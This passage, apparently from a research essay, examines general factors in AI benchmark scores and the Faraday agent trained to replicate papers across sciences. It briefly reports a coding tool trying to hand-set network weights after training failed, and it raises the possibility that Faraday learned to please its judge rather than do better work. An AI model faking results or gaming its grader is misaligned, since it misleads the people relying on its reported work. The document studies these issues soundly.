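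Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. One component explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% typically for people. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, the first component explained about half. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

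The number of factors is not settled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) and a later study in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports one general factor but finds that scores on benchmarks with similar content, such as mathematics, are also related in ways that this factor does not explain.

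The most useful figures for research fields may be the rank correlations Epoch AI calculated between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. The correlation between protein biology and cellular omics is 0.74, which falls between these medians, so it's about what would be expected for almost any two AI benchmarks.

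A general factor can appear even when the underlying skills have nothing to do with each other. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills by 10 points a year each, and individual models differ from the trend by about 3 points, independently for each skill. Among models spread evenly over three years, the release date contributes a variance of 75 to each score and the individual differences contribute 9. The correlation between the two skills is then

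75 / (75 + 9) ≈ 0.89.

Among models released in the same three months, it would be only about 0.05.

When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the general component still explained 77% of the variation, so release dates are only part of the explanation, at least for those five benchmarks. The trend should also matter less in *NatureBench*, because its models all date from the first half of 2026. Other possible causes include overlapping training data and a few companies having enough money to improve everything at once.

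Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among the newest models in the study, the general component explained only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks, but there were only four such models. After Krakauer removed the general component from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average, because the general component is close to a plain average of the five scores. The remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4.

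Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for a general factor. In a "deep" world, seemingly unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve many together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a smaller second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, mostly Claude models, are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what Anthropic has concentrated on.

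In a deep world, an agent that got better at replicating ML papers would also get better at replicating antenna papers, but in a contingent world it might not until somebody trained it on antenna simulations. A general factor helps predict which of today's agents will do well in a new field, but it does not show which skill is responsible.

### Training an agent on replication

A more direct test is to train an agent in one field and measure whether it improves in another. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, using a collection of tasks called Replica and an agent called Faraday.

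Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of an H200 GPU to run the experiment and produce the figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run a faithful smaller version. The 242 training tasks come from ML papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting, protein structure and materials.

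Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and can give instructions to Codex with GPT-5.5, which writes much of the code. Falck and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high reward:

1. Faraday attempts the same task eight times.
2. A judge, also GPT-5.5 in Codex, inspects each attempt and can rerun its code. It scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria, such as whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent acted honestly. The average is the reward.
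3. Each attempt's reward *rᵢ* is compared with the average of the other seven:

   *Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (1/7) × Σ *rⱼ*, summed over *j* ≠ *i*.

4. The training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely if it is negative. An attempt that scores 0.7 when the others average 0.5 has an *A* of +0.2. In the later stages, the judge also estimates which steps mattered most, and these have more influence.

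After the training, Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 73% of the ML tasks and 60% of the science tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third. Before the training, the same model with the same scaffold and access to Codex was the weakest agent tested. Only the training changed, so it must have caused the improvement, including in sciences it did not cover.

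Better instructions did not replace the training. Falck and colleagues had Opus 4.8 rewrite Codex's prompt 24 times in response to the judge's feedback, but this had little effect on the scores.

### What Faraday learned

The examples suggest that Faraday acquired habits that would be useful in many fields. One task came from a chemistry paper in which a neural network turns points in an abstract space into new molecules. Codex, working alone, built a simplified version that could not generate molecules, and its figure showed existing ones from the dataset. Faraday's version generated new ones. In another task, the Codex tool tried to set a network's weights by hand after training had failed, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so they are not typical.

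Faraday's advantage probably doesn't come from remembering the papers. The researchers changed the dataset or the claim in 20 tasks, half of them based on science papers, so that the published figure was no longer the right answer. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of the 20.

It is harder to tell how far the training transferred between fields. Faraday scored 73% on the same ML tasks it was trained on, and Replica has no separate set of new ML papers. The drop to 60% therefore combines the effects of a new field and new tasks. Nearly all the test papers also train or use neural networks, so they are only partly from other fields. The results show that Faraday's skills extend to new subjects, but not that they extend to papers without ML.

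Faraday may also have learned what the judge scores highly, since the same kind of judge graded the test. People ranked attempts at ten ML tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. Their agreement with the main judge was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.30 between two people. In a separate study, experts placed Faraday above both competitors in 29 of 41 rankings. But the study included only Faraday attempts that the judge had scored at least 0.2 higher than both competitors', so it does not show that people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

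Replica also compares ML papers with papers from other sciences under the same rules, which PaperBench and *PaperBenchX* cannot do. The science papers were generally harder for all the agents. Falck and colleagues suggest that these papers may require expertise from several fields. The papers' age could be another reason. Recent papers were harder for every agent, and the ML papers go back to 1990, while the oldest science paper is from 2012. Comparing papers from the same years would show how much of the gap is due to the field.

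### An experiment on papers without machine learning

To find out whether training on ML papers builds general research skill, researchers would have to test the trained agent on papers that use no ML. The main explanations predict different results:

| What the training mainly improves | New ML papers | Social science papers, analysed in Python | Antenna papers, simulated in HFSS |
|---|---|---|---|
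| General research skill | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Use of Python and its libraries | Large gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Familiarity with ML methods | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |

A useful summary would be the ratio

*T* = gain on papers from the other field / gain on new ML papers.

If training raised an agent's score by 10 points on new ML papers and 8 points on social science papers, *T* would be 0.8, the second gain divided by the first. Social science and antenna papers would need similar room for improvement, because a small gain might otherwise only mean that the tasks were too easy or too hard. Scoring with fixed numerical tolerances would be better than reusing the judge from training, because the agent could not gain points by learning what that judge rewards.

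The experiment also needs a second copy of the model, given the same amount of training on ordinary programming tasks. If this copy improved just as much on the antenna papers, practice at replication would not explain the first copy's improvement. A third copy, trained on social science papers and tested on ML, would show whether transfer works in both directions.

The number of test papers could be a problem. If gains varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average gain of 5 points with 80% probability would take about

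(2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 125

tasks in each field. Falck and colleagues estimate that three ML conferences alone could supply 36,000 tasks a year. Tasks in specialist simulators are much scarcer: PaperBenchX has only 21 in radio-frequency engineering.
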